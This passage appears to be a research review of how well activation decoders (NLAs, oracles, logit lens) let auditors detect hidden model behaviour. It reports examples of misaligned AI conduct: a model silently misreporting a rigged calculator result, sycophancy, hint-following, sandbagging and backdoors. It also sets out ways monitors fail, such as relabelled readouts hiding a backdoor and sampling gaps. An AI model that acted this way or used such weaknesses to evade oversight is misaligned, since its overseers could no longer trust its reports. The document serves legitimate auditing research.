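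Most readers without the transcript made significant gains only on the kind of exchange and the assistant's actions. They did badly on topic, even though readouts usually get it right. A false account can share the true one's broad subject and differ in only one detail, as the time-travelling adventure did.

Part of the problem may be that the activation lacks the detail. Denamganaï's probe predicts a sentence embedding of the transcript, a vector that summarises its meaning, and compares it with each account. Using the transcript's actual embedding instead raised the gain from 17 to 81 per cent. An embedding can therefore express most of the differences, but the probe recovered too little of it from the activation. A probe trained for one question might recover more.

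Denamganaï suggests that NLA training contributes as well. Two accounts that differ in one claim are nearly the same text, so a reconstructor whose output changes smoothly with the text will produce nearly the same vector from both. Accounts of different conversations differ in many places, so their vectors are far apart. This is a conjecture, but it fits the results.

### Other decoders on the same lineups

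Other ways of turning the activation into text did no better. An activation oracle for Gemma was given the prompt "Describe this text." and never saw the accounts in the lineup. When the oracle read the same layer as the NLA, the AI judge using its answers gained 60 per cent on identification and 19 per cent on discrimination. At the oracle's usual layer, the gains were 47 and 8 per cent.

The logit lens did worse. It applies the model's final output step to an activation and lists the most likely tokens. The judge's gains from the top 30 tokens were 6 per cent on identification and 2 per cent on discrimination for Qwen, and 21 per cent and 7 per cent for Gemma.

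This was an imperfect test of the oracle, because the oracle had not been trained on that request or on the NLA's layer, and an auditor would normally ask about a specific suspicion. Asking the oracle to choose between competing accounts might work better if the auditor can name them, but Denamganaï has not yet tried this.

The outputs of the oracle and Gemma's NLA also had little in common. A judge model split their outputs for the same activation into short concepts. The NLA's readouts did not support 71 per cent of the oracle's concepts, and the oracle's answers did not support 84 per cent of the NLA's. In the first conversations Denamganaï inspected, the oracle described the conversation's topic, while the NLA described the format and plan of the coming reply. Both could be right, but one would seldom confirm the other's details.

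### How far the lineup results reach

The results with the transcript are near-perfect partly because a judge with the transcript had already removed the rival accounts it found hard to reject. The gains for readouts could also be slightly too high, because a readout from the wrong conversation may push a reader towards a rival and so lower the floor from which the gains are measured. The experiment used one activation per conversation from two fairly small models, whereas an auditor can read many activations.

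In other ways an auditor's task is harder than the lineups, where a reader only has to rank accounts of the same conversation. An auditor with a single suspicion has to decide whether to accept it, and needs a standard of evidence that works across many transcripts.

The transcript was always going to be the best evidence in this test. Let Y be whether an account is true, Z the readout, h the activation and T the transcript. I(Y; Z) is the mutual information between Y and Z, meaning how much knowing the readout reduces uncertainty about whether the account is true. When the transcript settles the question:

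I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T)

The target model computes the activation from the transcript, and the verbalizer writes the readout from the activation, so neither step can add information about something the transcript already settles. The lineups test only such things, so they can't reveal any advantage decoders have on questions that the transcript doesn't settle, such as what the model intends. But the lineups are the easy case, because the answer is in the text, and failure on them gives no reason to expect success on the harder questions. In a separate test of whether a hint had caused a model's answer, which the transcript doesn't settle, readouts again helped very little.

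### Conjoint recognition

In *Conjoint Recognition*, Brainerd, Reyna and Mojardin (1999) proposed a model of human memory that helps explain the gap between identification and discrimination. In conjoint-recognition experiments, people study a list and then judge studied items, related lures and unrelated new items. One group is told to accept only studied items, another only related lures, and a third both.

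Stahl and Klauer (2008), in *A Simplified Conjoint Recognition Paradigm*, describe the model step by step. A person who retrieves the verbatim trace of an item can judge it correctly. Otherwise, the person accepts the item if its gist matches something they studied. If they retrieve neither trace, they guess. For people who have to accept only studied items, this gives:

P(accept studied item) = Vt + (1 − Vt)Gt + (1 − Vt)(1 − Gt)b

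P(accept related lure) = (1 − Vr)Gr + (1 − Vr)(1 − Gr)b

P(accept unrelated item) = b

Vt is the probability that a studied item brings back its own verbatim trace. Vr is the probability that a lure brings back the verbatim trace of the studied item it resembles, which leads the person to reject the lure (recollection rejection). The equation for lures therefore contains only 1 − Vr. Gt and Gr are the probabilities of a gist match for studied items and lures when verbatim retrieval fails, and b is the probability of accepting an item by guessing.

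The other instructions let researchers separate V from G. People told to accept only lures reject a studied item if they retrieve its verbatim trace, but accept it if they retrieve only its gist. If they guess at the same rate as the first group, the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates for studied items equals Vt.

The equations can also describe an auditor who compares accounts with a readout. Here, V is the probability that the readout contains the detail that confirms the true account or contradicts the false one. G is the probability that an account fits the readout's theme when that detail is missing, and b is the probability that the auditor accepts an account with no support. In an invented example, G is 0.70 for true accounts and 0.65 for close false ones, and b is 0.10. These numbers are not estimates for any decoder.

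If V is only 0.05 for both kinds of account, the probabilities of acceptance are:

true account: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.74

close false account: 0.95 × 0.65 + 0.95 × 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.65

Raising V to 0.60 changes the picture:

| Invented value of V | True account | Close false account | Unrelated account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

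With little verbatim detail, the auditor rejects nearly all unrelated accounts but accepts close false ones almost as often as true ones. Similarly, Denamganaï's readers could usually tell which conversation a readout described but rarely had enough information to reject a false account of it.

Better recovery of the theme would not fix this. When V is the same for both kinds of account, the gap between their acceptance rates is:

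gap = V + (1 − V)(1 − b)(Gt − Gr)

Suppose V stays at 0.05 while Gt rises from 0.70 to 0.95 and Gr from 0.65 to 0.90. The gap remains 9 percentage points, but the auditor now accepts 86 per cent of close false accounts instead of 65 per cent. A decoder that improved only at reading themes would make both true accounts and close false ones more convincing.

Experiments on people support treating verbatim detail and gist as separate quantities. Stahl and Klauer devised a simpler version of the test, in which all participants label each item as studied, related or new. They found that repeating the studied items increased verbatim memory for them but not gist memory, while including more examples of each category increased gist memory. When a lure came immediately after the studied item it resembled, only Vr rose, which suggests that a recent reminder of the exact detail helps people reject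 a lure. *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model* (Liu and Brainerd, 2026) analysed 176 conditions from 26 articles that used this version and concluded that it reliably separates verbatim from gist memory, although its format makes recollection rejection harder.

This is one of several models, and *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* fits a different one to people's confidence ratings in 11 studies. In one study, the lures were studied words changed from singular to plural or from plural to singular.

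The basic equations leave out invented details, which are common in readouts. Liu and Brainerd describe a later version of the model that includes two similar errors in human memory. In erroneous recollection rejection, a studied item brings back the trace of a different studied item, and the person wrongly rejects the first. The other error is phantom recollection of a lure. Similarly, an invented username in a readout could lead an auditor to reject a true account, and might occasionally match a false one.

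If E is the probability of an erroneous rejection when the correct detail is missing, then:

P(accept true account) = Vt + (1 − Vt)(1 − E)[Gt + (1 − Gt)b]

In the invented example with V at 0.05, setting E to 0.30 lowers the acceptance of true accounts from 0.74 to 0.54. A wrong username would usually count against the false account too, so it wouldn't necessarily favor that account. But an auditor who trusted the username could reject both accounts.

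### What a reconstruction score cannot certify

NLA training compares each reconstruction with one activation. It neither measures nor requires a readout's ability to rule out a close false account. Denamganaï proves that even a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a readout that an auditor can use to rule out such an account.

Suppose an NLA's readouts are accurate. Now change the verbalizer so that it writes "planting a backdoor" wherever it used to write "repairing a flaw", and the reverse. Then change the reconstructor so that it swaps the phrases back before rebuilding the activation. If AV is the verbalizer, AR is the reconstructor and σ is the swap, then:

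(AR ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV

The steps run from right to left, and σ⁻¹ undoes σ, so every activation gets the same reconstruction as before. Any score that depends only on the reconstructions is therefore unchanged. But an auditor who takes the new text literally will mistake every backdoor for a repair and vice versa.

The argument works for any relabelling that never gives two texts the same replacement. An extreme relabelling could replace every readout with an unrelated one. Readers would then do no better than with evidence from the wrong conversation, even though the reconstruction score hadn't changed. An auditor's success depends on whether the verbalizer uses words the way the auditor understands them, which the score doesn't measure.

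This proof concerns only what is possible. Better reconstruction could still tend to go with more useful readouts among the NLAs that training produces. The warm start and the penalty that keeps the text readable make a wholesale relabelling unlikely. The closest thing to a real case is Dingeto's private codes, in which "market" stood for a forest, but those came from very small models.

Denamganaï found little sign of private codes in the released Qwen NLA. When an outside model reworded a readout, the reconstruction moved a median of only 2 per cent as far as it would have for a readout of a different activation. About 5 per cent of the rewordings moved it more than a quarter as far, and nothing in their text distinguished them from the rest.

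Gemma's reconstructor also did as well as Qwen's at using Qwen's readouts to reject rival accounts. With Gemma's readouts, Gemma's own reconstructor gained 12 percentage points more than Qwen's, which suggests that those readouts use some private convention. That advantage reversed when the true account was a paraphrase, and Denamganaï has no explanation for this. Since both NLAs were bad at telling true accounts from rivals, private conventions are unlikely to be the main cause of the poor results.

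During ordinary training, an NLA can also get better at reconstruction without becoming more useful. Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs on auditing tasks, such as determining whether a hint had misled a model and catching a fabrication that the model didn't mention. Results on every task improved early in training, but longer training made some of them worse. The NLA with the most training or the highest reconstruction score is therefore not necessarily the best one for an audit.

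Šekrst and Geld reach a similar conclusion about readouts in plain English with no relabelling. They divide a description into a part that identifies an activation and a part that states what it does. In their example, an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the description adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the claim about bad news does not lower the reconstruction score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the rebuilt vector.

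One objection is that claims about what a state does can affect the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rewarded" to "penalized", the difference was large enough to alter the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but they reply that the score depends on where the words move the vector, whether or not the words describe the state correctly. Only a separate experiment on the model showed that the state affected its choice. They argue that even this experiment leaves open whether the state was a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a disposition to give a certain answer.

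Šekrst and Geld's argument lacks a direct test on the claims that concern them most, which are about what the model was doing and why. The claims that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted from readouts were all about the input text. Reconstruction might be a better check on claims about the model than Šekrst and Geld expect, though nothing in the training objective gives a reason to think so.

They compare this to a police lineup, in which a witness may describe a suspect well enough for police to pick out the right person without establishing what that person did. In the login example, a readout could identify the edit to the password check and produce a good reconstruction, but still give the wrong reason for the edit.

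## Numbers, reasoning steps and the hidden cause of an answer

Some safety problems involve a specific calculation or cause rather than a theme. A model might work out the right answer and give a wrong one, agree with a user only because the user wants it to, or form a plan without writing any of it down. Catching these requires a readout that shows a value the model hasn't written yet, or the reason it chose one answer over another. Decoders mostly do badly at both, although in one case an NLA recovered the exact number that mattered.

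### Predicting a number before the model writes it

Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B arithmetic problems and made it answer without written reasoning. They saved its activations just before it answered and asked an oracle what number was coming. Four of the problems had the answers −8,369, 909, 2,408 and 138. The oracle answered "the number 10" for all four when asked whether the model was about to produce a number. When asked about the planned answer, it usually gave 12, and once gave 123456789. It did no better when it could read the whole problem, and it gave the same numbers even for 1 + 1.

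The researchers point out that the oracle may favour certain numbers and still rank the right one highly. They didn't test this rigorously, but it would resemble how Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions. Some of the problems may also have been too hard for Qwen to solve without written steps, in which case the activation had no correct answer to recover, but that can't explain the failure on 1 + 1.

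An auditor who tried only one problem would see a definite number and might believe it, but trying several would soon show that the oracle's answer never changed.

### Silent steps in competition mathematics

In June 2026, another group tested whether NLAs can reveal the steps of a model's silent calculations. They gave three open models about 900 competition problems for school pupils and asked them to answer immediately. The released NLA for each model then described the activation at the last token before the answer. Copies of Claude Opus 4.7 graded each readout on whether it revealed the model's answer, method, intermediate values and any mistake.

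Gemma-3-27B solved only 15 per cent of the problems this way and Llama-3.3-70B solved 18 per cent, so the researchers concentrated on the 123 easiest, of which each model solved 45. Readouts often contained the number the model later gave, but it rarely stood out from the other numbers in them. Few contained coherent steps leading to the answer.

One of the best readouts came from a problem about the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (−1, −5). It included the method, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2, with only a little irrelevant material. For a problem about the number of diagonals in an octagon, the readout gave the formula, n(n − 3)/2, and the correct answer, 20.

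Even a correct formula doesn't show how Gemma got its answer of 20, because Gemma may have memorised the number and recalled the formula alongside it. The researchers found some weak evidence that Gemma used the formula. It could apply the formula when asked, and the formula appeared in readouts one layer before the answer.

Readouts almost never explained a wrong answer. Gemma got 763 problems wrong, and about 3 per cent of the readouts for these contained even an ambiguous hint of the mistake. Only two gave a reasonably clear one. One of the two came from a problem about finding the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The right answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. The readout described a search for the smallest "pseudoprime" and mentioned Carmichael numbers, composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, the smallest of which is 561.

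The researchers edited this readout so that it described the right problem and steered Gemma with the difference, as in the rabbit-and-mouse experiment. Gemma then corrected its answer. When the researchers repeated the procedure on 65 promising cases, edits to a problem's own readout corrected 11 of them, and edits borrowed from a random other problem corrected 10. In many of these cases, any disturbance may have been enough to change the wrong answer, so Gemma's correction is not good evidence that the readout had identified the cause. Opus 4.7 could also guess the Carmichael mistake from just the problem and the wrong answer.

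The reasoning in these readouts could therefore be confabulated. A verbalizer that recovers the problem and the likely answer can generate plausible steps between them. An oracle for Qwen3-8B seemed to do this. When it could read the activations of the problem's text, it wrote out a solution even to problems the target model had got completely wrong.

Some of the numbers may also have been missing from the activations. The researchers trained probes to predict the first token of Gemma's answer. Probes on the last layer were right about 80 per cent of the time. Probes on the layer that the NLA reads, two thirds of the way through the model, did no better than always guessing "1", which is right 35 per cent of the time. Gemma may not have computed its answer by that layer, though this is tentative because the probes had little training data.

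The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B produced reconstructions that differed between problems but hardly changed when the researchers altered only the key number in a problem. The NLA had recovered some of what the problem was about but lost the value that the answer depended on.

### Intermediate concepts and the "global workspace"

Other intermediate results are easier to recover. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares part of a model's processing with the brain activity that people can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which replicated the core claims on Qwen3.6-27B, the scientific claim is that a model processing a token stores some of its intermediate variables in a "cognitive space" that researchers can find.

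WorkspaceBench, a 2026 benchmark by Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, tests whether decoders can recover these variables, also using Qwen3.6-27B. In one example, the model must give the chemical symbol of the element with atomic number 26. To answer "Fe", it presumably has to represent "iron", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. The benchmark includes only questions that the model answers correctly more than 80 per cent of the time without written reasoning.

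NLAs revealed much of this content, according to Denamganaï's account of the benchmark. But nearly every readout also contained a claim that the surrounding text contradicted. Blank and colleagues conclude that if most of the claims they can check are false, the rest deserve little confidence.

Counting the readouts with at least one false claim is a harsh way to measure accuracy. If a readout makes ten independent claims and each is 80 per cent likely to be true, the chance of at least one false claim is:

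1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

So nearly every readout could contain an error even if most claims were true. But other studies of NLAs have found that most claims are unsupported.

A bigger problem is that the researchers chose many of the questions because they could infer the intermediate variable from the prompt. A language model given only the prompt can also infer it, and this baseline did well. An NLA that recovered the question could likewise supply "iron" from its own training. The benchmark shows that a readout can include an unspoken step, but not that the NLA got the step from the target model's calculation.

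"Iron" is also closely tied to the question's theme, unlike an arbitrary number. In a small experiment on counting the characters in a line, an independent researcher compared an NLA with the J-lens, a tool related to the logit lens. The J-lens revealed the model's character count, while the NLA's readouts contained only vaguer, confabulated descriptions of the situation.

### Missing information and changes of mind

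A decoder that can't recover the numbers might still help an auditor if it could show that a model's reasoning had a gap. Jakkli and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of problems. One version of a problem about a swimming pool gave its length and width, 25 m and 10 m. The other gave only its floor area, 250 m², so the model couldn't work out the dimensions and became visibly confused.

They then found 54 neutral phrases in the model's reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", which didn't indicate whether the problem was complete. They asked the oracle whether the model was missing information in three situations:

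| Problem | Words at the point the oracle read | Oracle answered that information was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete version | 57% |

The first and third situations had identical words at the reading point, but the model lacked information only in the third. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of the 54 cases. It never correctly identified the missing information, and it invented everything it described as missing from the complete problems. The higher rate in the second situation therefore probably came from differences in wording.

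The oracle may not be the only cause of this failure. A model might not represent the gap in its information while processing a bland phrase like "That means we only need to". If it doesn't, an auditor has to know where in the reasoning to look.

The oracle did slightly better at explaining why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning. Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 turning points in Qwen's work on arithmetic problems, choosing ones where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. In one, Qwen had just arrived at −4006 and was about to recheck its last step. The oracle gave a correct and specific reason about 10 per cent of the time. After the researchers removed cases that a language model could work out from the preceding text, about 5 per cent remained.

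That rate is low, but a language model that saw only the words the oracle was reading got none of 181 cases right. It got 51 right when it also saw the original problem, so much of the oracle's success could come from context. When the oracle had to choose among four possible kinds of change, it was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for a language model given the same words. With only 15 questions, that is a difference of about three answers.

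These results are for the original oracles. Bauer and colleagues' retrained versions may do better on missing information and number prediction, but it isn't clear by how much.

### Did the user's opinion change the answer?

A model that agrees with a user may have reached the same view independently, or it may be giving in to the user's preference (sycophancy). The answer can be identical in both cases.

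Jakkli and colleagues used moral dilemmas on which Qwen3-32B reliably changed its answer from A to B when the user expressed a preference. Its written reasoning justified B without mentioning that preference. They asked an oracle questions such as "Is this answer influenced by the user?" on ten transcripts with the preference and ten without it.

The results are reported as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sycophantic transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The oracle reached 0.60 when it read the model's whole turn and did worse at most of the other points. It reached only 0.55 when predicting whether the model was about to answer A or B.

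A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers tested it on the examples it had trained on, so that figure is probably too high. With ten transcripts of each kind, an AUC of 0.60 has a margin of error of about ±0.25. This experiment alone can't show that the activations contained information the oracle missed.

Denamganaï's hint-following test provides better evidence. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, first with no hint and then with a hint pointing to one of the options. The hint might be a professor's opinion, a label giving the answer, grading code or an answer obtained through unauthorised access.

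Suppose Qwen answers B without a hint. If a professor recommends D and Qwen switches to D, the hint caused the answer. If the professor recommends B and Qwen stays with B, the hint did not cause it. Both transcripts contain a recommendation followed by the recommended letter, so readers can't tell the two cases apart without the run that had no hint, and the evidence they are given doesn't include it.

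A reader who knows the subject could cheat by assuming the hint was decisive whenever it pointed to a wrong option. On MMLU, a set of general academic questions, this shortcut has an AUC of 0.82. Denamganaï therefore also scored the readers on cases where every hint pointed to a wrong option, which made the shortcut useless.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's AUC, academic questions | 0.73 | 0.87 |
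| Probe's AUC, questions on hazardous knowledge | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| NLA readouts that mentioned a hint | 0 of 465 | 0 of 630 |
| Largest gain from an NLA readout | 8% | 8% |

The gain is on the same scale as in the lineup tests. An AI judge gained nothing from Qwen's readouts when judging whether the hint had caused the answer. The readouts described the question, its topic and the fact that the model was about to answer. They barely helped readers identify the kind of hint, even though the hint was in the prompt. The logit lens and an activation oracle did no better, though the oracle again received only a general request.

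The probe's success means that the activation differs between the two cases, but it doesn't mean that the model represents the thought "I followed the hint". The probe could be detecting something that accompanies following the hint, such as uncertainty about the answer. It still reached 0.84, though with a wide margin of error, on academic questions that Qwen got wrong both with and without the hint. Using only these questions makes the two groups more similar in difficulty.

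The choice of token may explain the missing hints. Denamganaï read the activation just before the answer, where a probe worked best. In the random-number experiment with Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found clear references to the reward at the end of the line of code that described the reward. A hint may dominate the activation while the model is reading it but have much less influence on the activation by the time the model answers.

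Yet a readout can include both the pressure and the answer without revealing the connection between them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood asked Qwen and Gemma models opinion questions with and without pressure towards one option. The pressure came from a user's stated preference, a survey of what most people chose, or four example questions whose answers were all the same letter. An answer counted as swayed only if it changed towards the option being pushed.

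Sood then trained a simple classifier on the words in the NLA readouts. These are its scores on 200 survey questions:

| What the classifier predicted | AUC |
|---|---|
| The option the model chose | At least 0.98 |
| The option the pressure favoured | 0.81 and 0.92, in the two cases Sood could measure |
| Whether the pressure changed the answer | 0.58–0.60 |

A classifier can use consistent differences in wording that a person wouldn't recognise as a description of pressure, so these scores don't mean that the readouts openly mentioned the pressure. Even with that advantage, the classifier could barely tell whether the pressure had made a difference. Probes on the same activations did better by 0.06 to 0.28.

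The classifier's score for swayed answers rose to between 0.83 and 0.92 on a second set of questions. That set had only 32 distinct claims, repeated with different invented users, so similar wording probably made the task easier. The models also gave in on 47 per cent of these trials, compared with 6 to 23 per cent for the survey questions.

To find out why the connection was missing, Sood added a sentence to each readout stating either that the user's opinion had influenced the model or that the model had reached its own conclusion. The reconstructor did no better with the true sentence than with the false one. If stating the cause doesn't improve reconstruction, NLA training doesn't reward the verbalizer for including it. The test may not be sensitive enough to detect a small benefit, since Dingeto found that changing a single claim rarely affects reconstruction much. But the result is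 consistent with Šekrst and Geld's argument that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does.

### The rigged calculator

One of Anthropic's case studies shows that an NLA can sometimes recover an exact number from a calculation the model does not write out. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, automated audits found that the model sometimes ignored tool outputs that were wrong or surprising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined one example in detail.

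The user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem, whose answer was 491, using a code-execution tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Its system prompt described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, but instructed the model to report results accurately.

The answer was arithmetically correct, but the user had asked for a result from the tool, and the model gave its own result without explaining the difference. This could be deliberate deception, or the model could have worked out 491 early and relied on it.

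The NLA readouts suggested that the model had calculated 491 in advance and then used that stored answer instead of the tool's result. They also mentioned deception and something being incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. The researchers therefore think the model registered the discrepancy as it answered and had not planned to deceive the user.

They checked this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to a particular output. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, so the graph doesn't depend on the NLA. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the original problem, before it called the tool. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. The model drew on both features when it wrote its answer, but more strongly on the one for 91.

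The graph addresses two doubts about the readouts. The first is that they come from text inversion, which would explain a readout of 492, because that number was in the tool's output, but not a readout of 491 before the model had written it. The second is that the NLA recovered the problem and solved it itself, but that wouldn't put an "ends in 91" feature into the target model. The graph confirms only the last two digits, though these are enough to distinguish 491 from 492.

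It is less clear why this number was readable when so many others were not. The problem was easy for a model as capable as Opus 4.6, and the answer stayed relevant from the question to the reply. The researchers also look for specific claims that recur over several tokens, which gives them a better chance of recognising a real number than a single readout would. They chose to present this single case, so it is weak evidence of how often an NLA would recover a number like this.

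The graph is better evidence for where 491 came from than for what the model intended, because its features concern the two numbers, not deception. The words about deception appeared once the model was giving an answer that conflicted with the tool's output, so the NLA could have inferred the discrepancy from those two numbers. The absence of such words at earlier tokens is weak evidence against a plan, because NLAs leave out so much.

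### Lies, errors and deliberate underperformance

A model might deliberately underperform, for example to seem less capable in a test. Suppose it gives a wrong answer to a chemistry question. To show from readouts that the error was deliberate, an auditor would need evidence that the model had worked out the right answer, that it intended to give a different one, and that this intention caused the error.

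The calculator case shows that the first kind of evidence is sometimes available, but ordinary errors can look the same, because a model can have the right answer partway through its processing and still give a wrong one by mistake. In one of the competition problems, the readout pointed to 11, the correct answer, but Gemma then gave 19. The experiment gave Gemma no reason to fail, and the researchers suggest something may have gone wrong in a later layer.

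A lasting intention should be easier to find than a brief one. A model that is trying to fail a whole exam has to keep that aim, or return to it, on every question. A decision to alter one number in a chemistry answer might affect only a few tokens, so a readout could show only the chemistry and miss the decision.

An auditor who found both the right answer and an intention to fail would still have to connect them to the wrong answer, and Sood's results suggest that readouts are weakest at making that connection. Both Sood and Denamganaï established the cause by running the model again without the pressure or the hint. An auditor could ask the same exam questions again after removing the model's apparent reason to fail. If the model's score rises sharply, lack of ability can't explain the earlier result. Denamganaï leaves tests of unspoken underperformance to future work.

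The same comparison could help with the login system. Suppose the model leaves out the password check for one account, and the readout is "security concern". The auditor can't tell from a single edit whether the omission was a mistake. If the model writes the check correctly for every other username each time the auditor repeats the task, carelessness becomes a much less likely explanation.

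## What a positive or negative reading is worth, and how to check it

Repeating the login task for other usernames takes time, so an auditor has to decide which readouts justify the effort. A positive reading, one that mentions the danger, may be wrong because the auditor's question suggested the danger. Even with a good detector, most positive readings are false alarms when the danger is rare. A negative reading may only mean that the auditor read the wrong tokens or layer.

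### Questions that suggest their own answers

An activation oracle's answers can depend on how an auditor words the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles for Opus 4.6 and found that simple changes to the wording moved scores by about 10 per cent in either direction. One version of a question was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and another was "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second contains the suspected reason, so an oracle could agree with it without using the activation. An auditor who put slightly different questions to two models could mistake an effect of wording for a difference between the models.

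An oracle can also invent an explanation based on the question itself. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle answered that users choose the name "C4YOURSELF" to be "sticky" in their minds, a theory about memorable brand names that had nothing to do with the request. The researchers found such inventions harder to interpret than those of NLAs, because an oracle can confabulate around the question. They had trained these oracles on a single narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

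Leading questions affect people too. In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" or "smashed into" each other. A week later they asked whether there had been any broken glass. The film showed none, but 32 per cent of the people who had heard "smashed into" remembered some, compared with 14 per cent of those who had heard "hit".

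Asking about a saved activation doesn't change it, whereas a leading question may change what a witness remembers. The auditor can therefore ask again in neutral words, or ask the opposite. If the oracle answers "yes" both when asked whether the model was hiding something and when asked whether the model was being open, neither answer is informative.

Another remedy is to produce the text before anyone asks a question, as NLAs do and as Zhao and colleagues do with AVPO. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to unprompted readouts for this reason. But searching hundreds of readouts for a suspicious word can bring the problem back, since some will probably contain the word by chance.

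### How often a flag is right

Suppose that 1 transcript in 200 is dangerous. A screen flags 80 per cent of the dangerous transcripts and 4 per cent of the harmless ones. (These numbers are invented, though 4 per cent is also the rate at which NLAs flagged ordinary coding transcripts for evaluation awareness.) The probability that a flagged transcript is dangerous is:

P(dangerous | flag) = (0.005 × 0.80) / (0.005 × 0.80 + 0.995 × 0.04) = 0.09

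Of 10,000 transcripts, 50 are dangerous, and the screen flags 40 of them. It also flags 398 of the 9,950 harmless ones, so only 40 of its 438 flags are correct.

The readout is still a good screen, because a person who reads the 438 transcripts it flags instead of all 10,000 will find four fifths of the dangerous ones. A flag alone would be a bad basis for an accusation, since about ten out of eleven flagged transcripts are not dangerous.

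A flag is worth more when the auditor already has a reason for suspicion. If a code review had put the chance of sabotage at 1 in 4, the same flag would raise it to 87 per cent. This calculation holds only if the false-alarm rate is measured on harmless transcripts that resemble the suspect one. A readout of "security concern" might be rare in general but common in honest security fixes. If it appeared in 60 per cent of those fixes and 80 per cent of backdoors, it would raise the chance of sabotage from 25 to only 31 per cent.

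Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their study of evaluation awareness. Besides ordinary use, they tested real conversations that Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Those conversations can look a lot like safety tests, so they are a harder control than everyday coding.

A second piece of evidence can help a great deal if it is independent of the first. In the first example, a flag is 20 times as likely for a dangerous transcript as for a harmless one (0.80 / 0.04). Two independent flags like this would raise the probability that a transcript is dangerous from 0.5 per cent to about 67 per cent. Two readouts from the same decoder are rarely close to independent, because whatever misled the decoder the first time will often mislead it again.

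### When the same claim keeps appearing

Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, but recurrence is better evidence for a theme than for a particular detail.

Suppose that when the verbalizer recovers the theme of the passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, it mentions the dynasty's official annals 30 per cent of the time, whether or not the passage does. Ten neighbouring activations would then produce about three mentions of the annals, even if none contained any information about them. Those mentions would be good evidence that the passage was about the dynasty, but no evidence that it mentioned the annals.

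To judge whether a detail in a readout is supported, the auditor needs to know how often it appears in readouts of other passages on the same theme. Seven mentions in ten readouts would be some evidence for the detail if the usual number were three. Without this comparison, an auditor might read too much into a word like "book", which Blasi Núñez and colleagues found in the NLA output for nearly every secret-keeping model they tested.

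A repeated detail is stronger evidence when it is hard to guess from the theme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust a specific claim more if it appears at several tokens, as 491 did in the case of the rigged calculator. The theme of arithmetic doesn't make 491 more likely than hundreds of other numbers. A verbalizer would produce a famous set of annals from the theme alone, so repeated mentions of them count for less.

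### When the readouts don't mention the danger

On Anthropic's blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, yet NLAs detected this suspicion in fewer transcripts than a grader who read the model's words did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to sampling. They used NLAs to read 50 tokens from responses several thousand tokens long, and the model's remark took up only a small part of each response.

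Sampling was only part of the problem. Even readouts from tokens right next to the remark didn't express awareness, so a larger sample would not necessarily have caught these cases. The researchers don't know why awareness was missing from those readouts.

Even so, sampling alone can miss a rare theme. If a dangerous theme is present at 1 per cent of tokens and the decoder reports it every time it reads one of them, reading 50 random tokens has a 39 per cent chance of finding it. If the decoder misses the theme half the time, the chance falls to 22 per cent. Raising it to 95 per cent would then take about 600 tokens, assuming the misses are independent, but on the blackmail test the decoder seems to have failed on neighbouring tokens together.

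These figures determine how much a clean result should reassure anyone. The table keeps the 4 per cent false-alarm rate and compares a screen that catches 80 per cent of dangerous transcripts with one that catches 22 per cent:

| Chance of danger beforehand | After no flag, if the screen catches 80% | After no flag, if the screen catches 22% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
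| 25% | 6.5% | 21% |

With the weaker screen, a clean result barely changes the auditor's estimate.

Reading more tokens takes a lot of compute. Each readout is about 500 tokens long, so 600 readouts from a single transcript add up to about 300,000 tokens. Training an NLA also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs to raise the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That NLA reads only one layer, which may not be the one that reveals the danger, as with Haiku 3.5's hidden motive.

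Some information may not be expressible in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor trigger, an input that switches on hidden behaviour. A model may be unable to describe its own trigger even when other interpretability methods can detect it, and a decoder built from that model might have the same limitation. The researchers call this concern speculative and say it doesn't seem to have been a barrier in their audits, but an audit that relied on readouts would have trouble discovering information that readouts can't express.

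### Other sources for the missing detail

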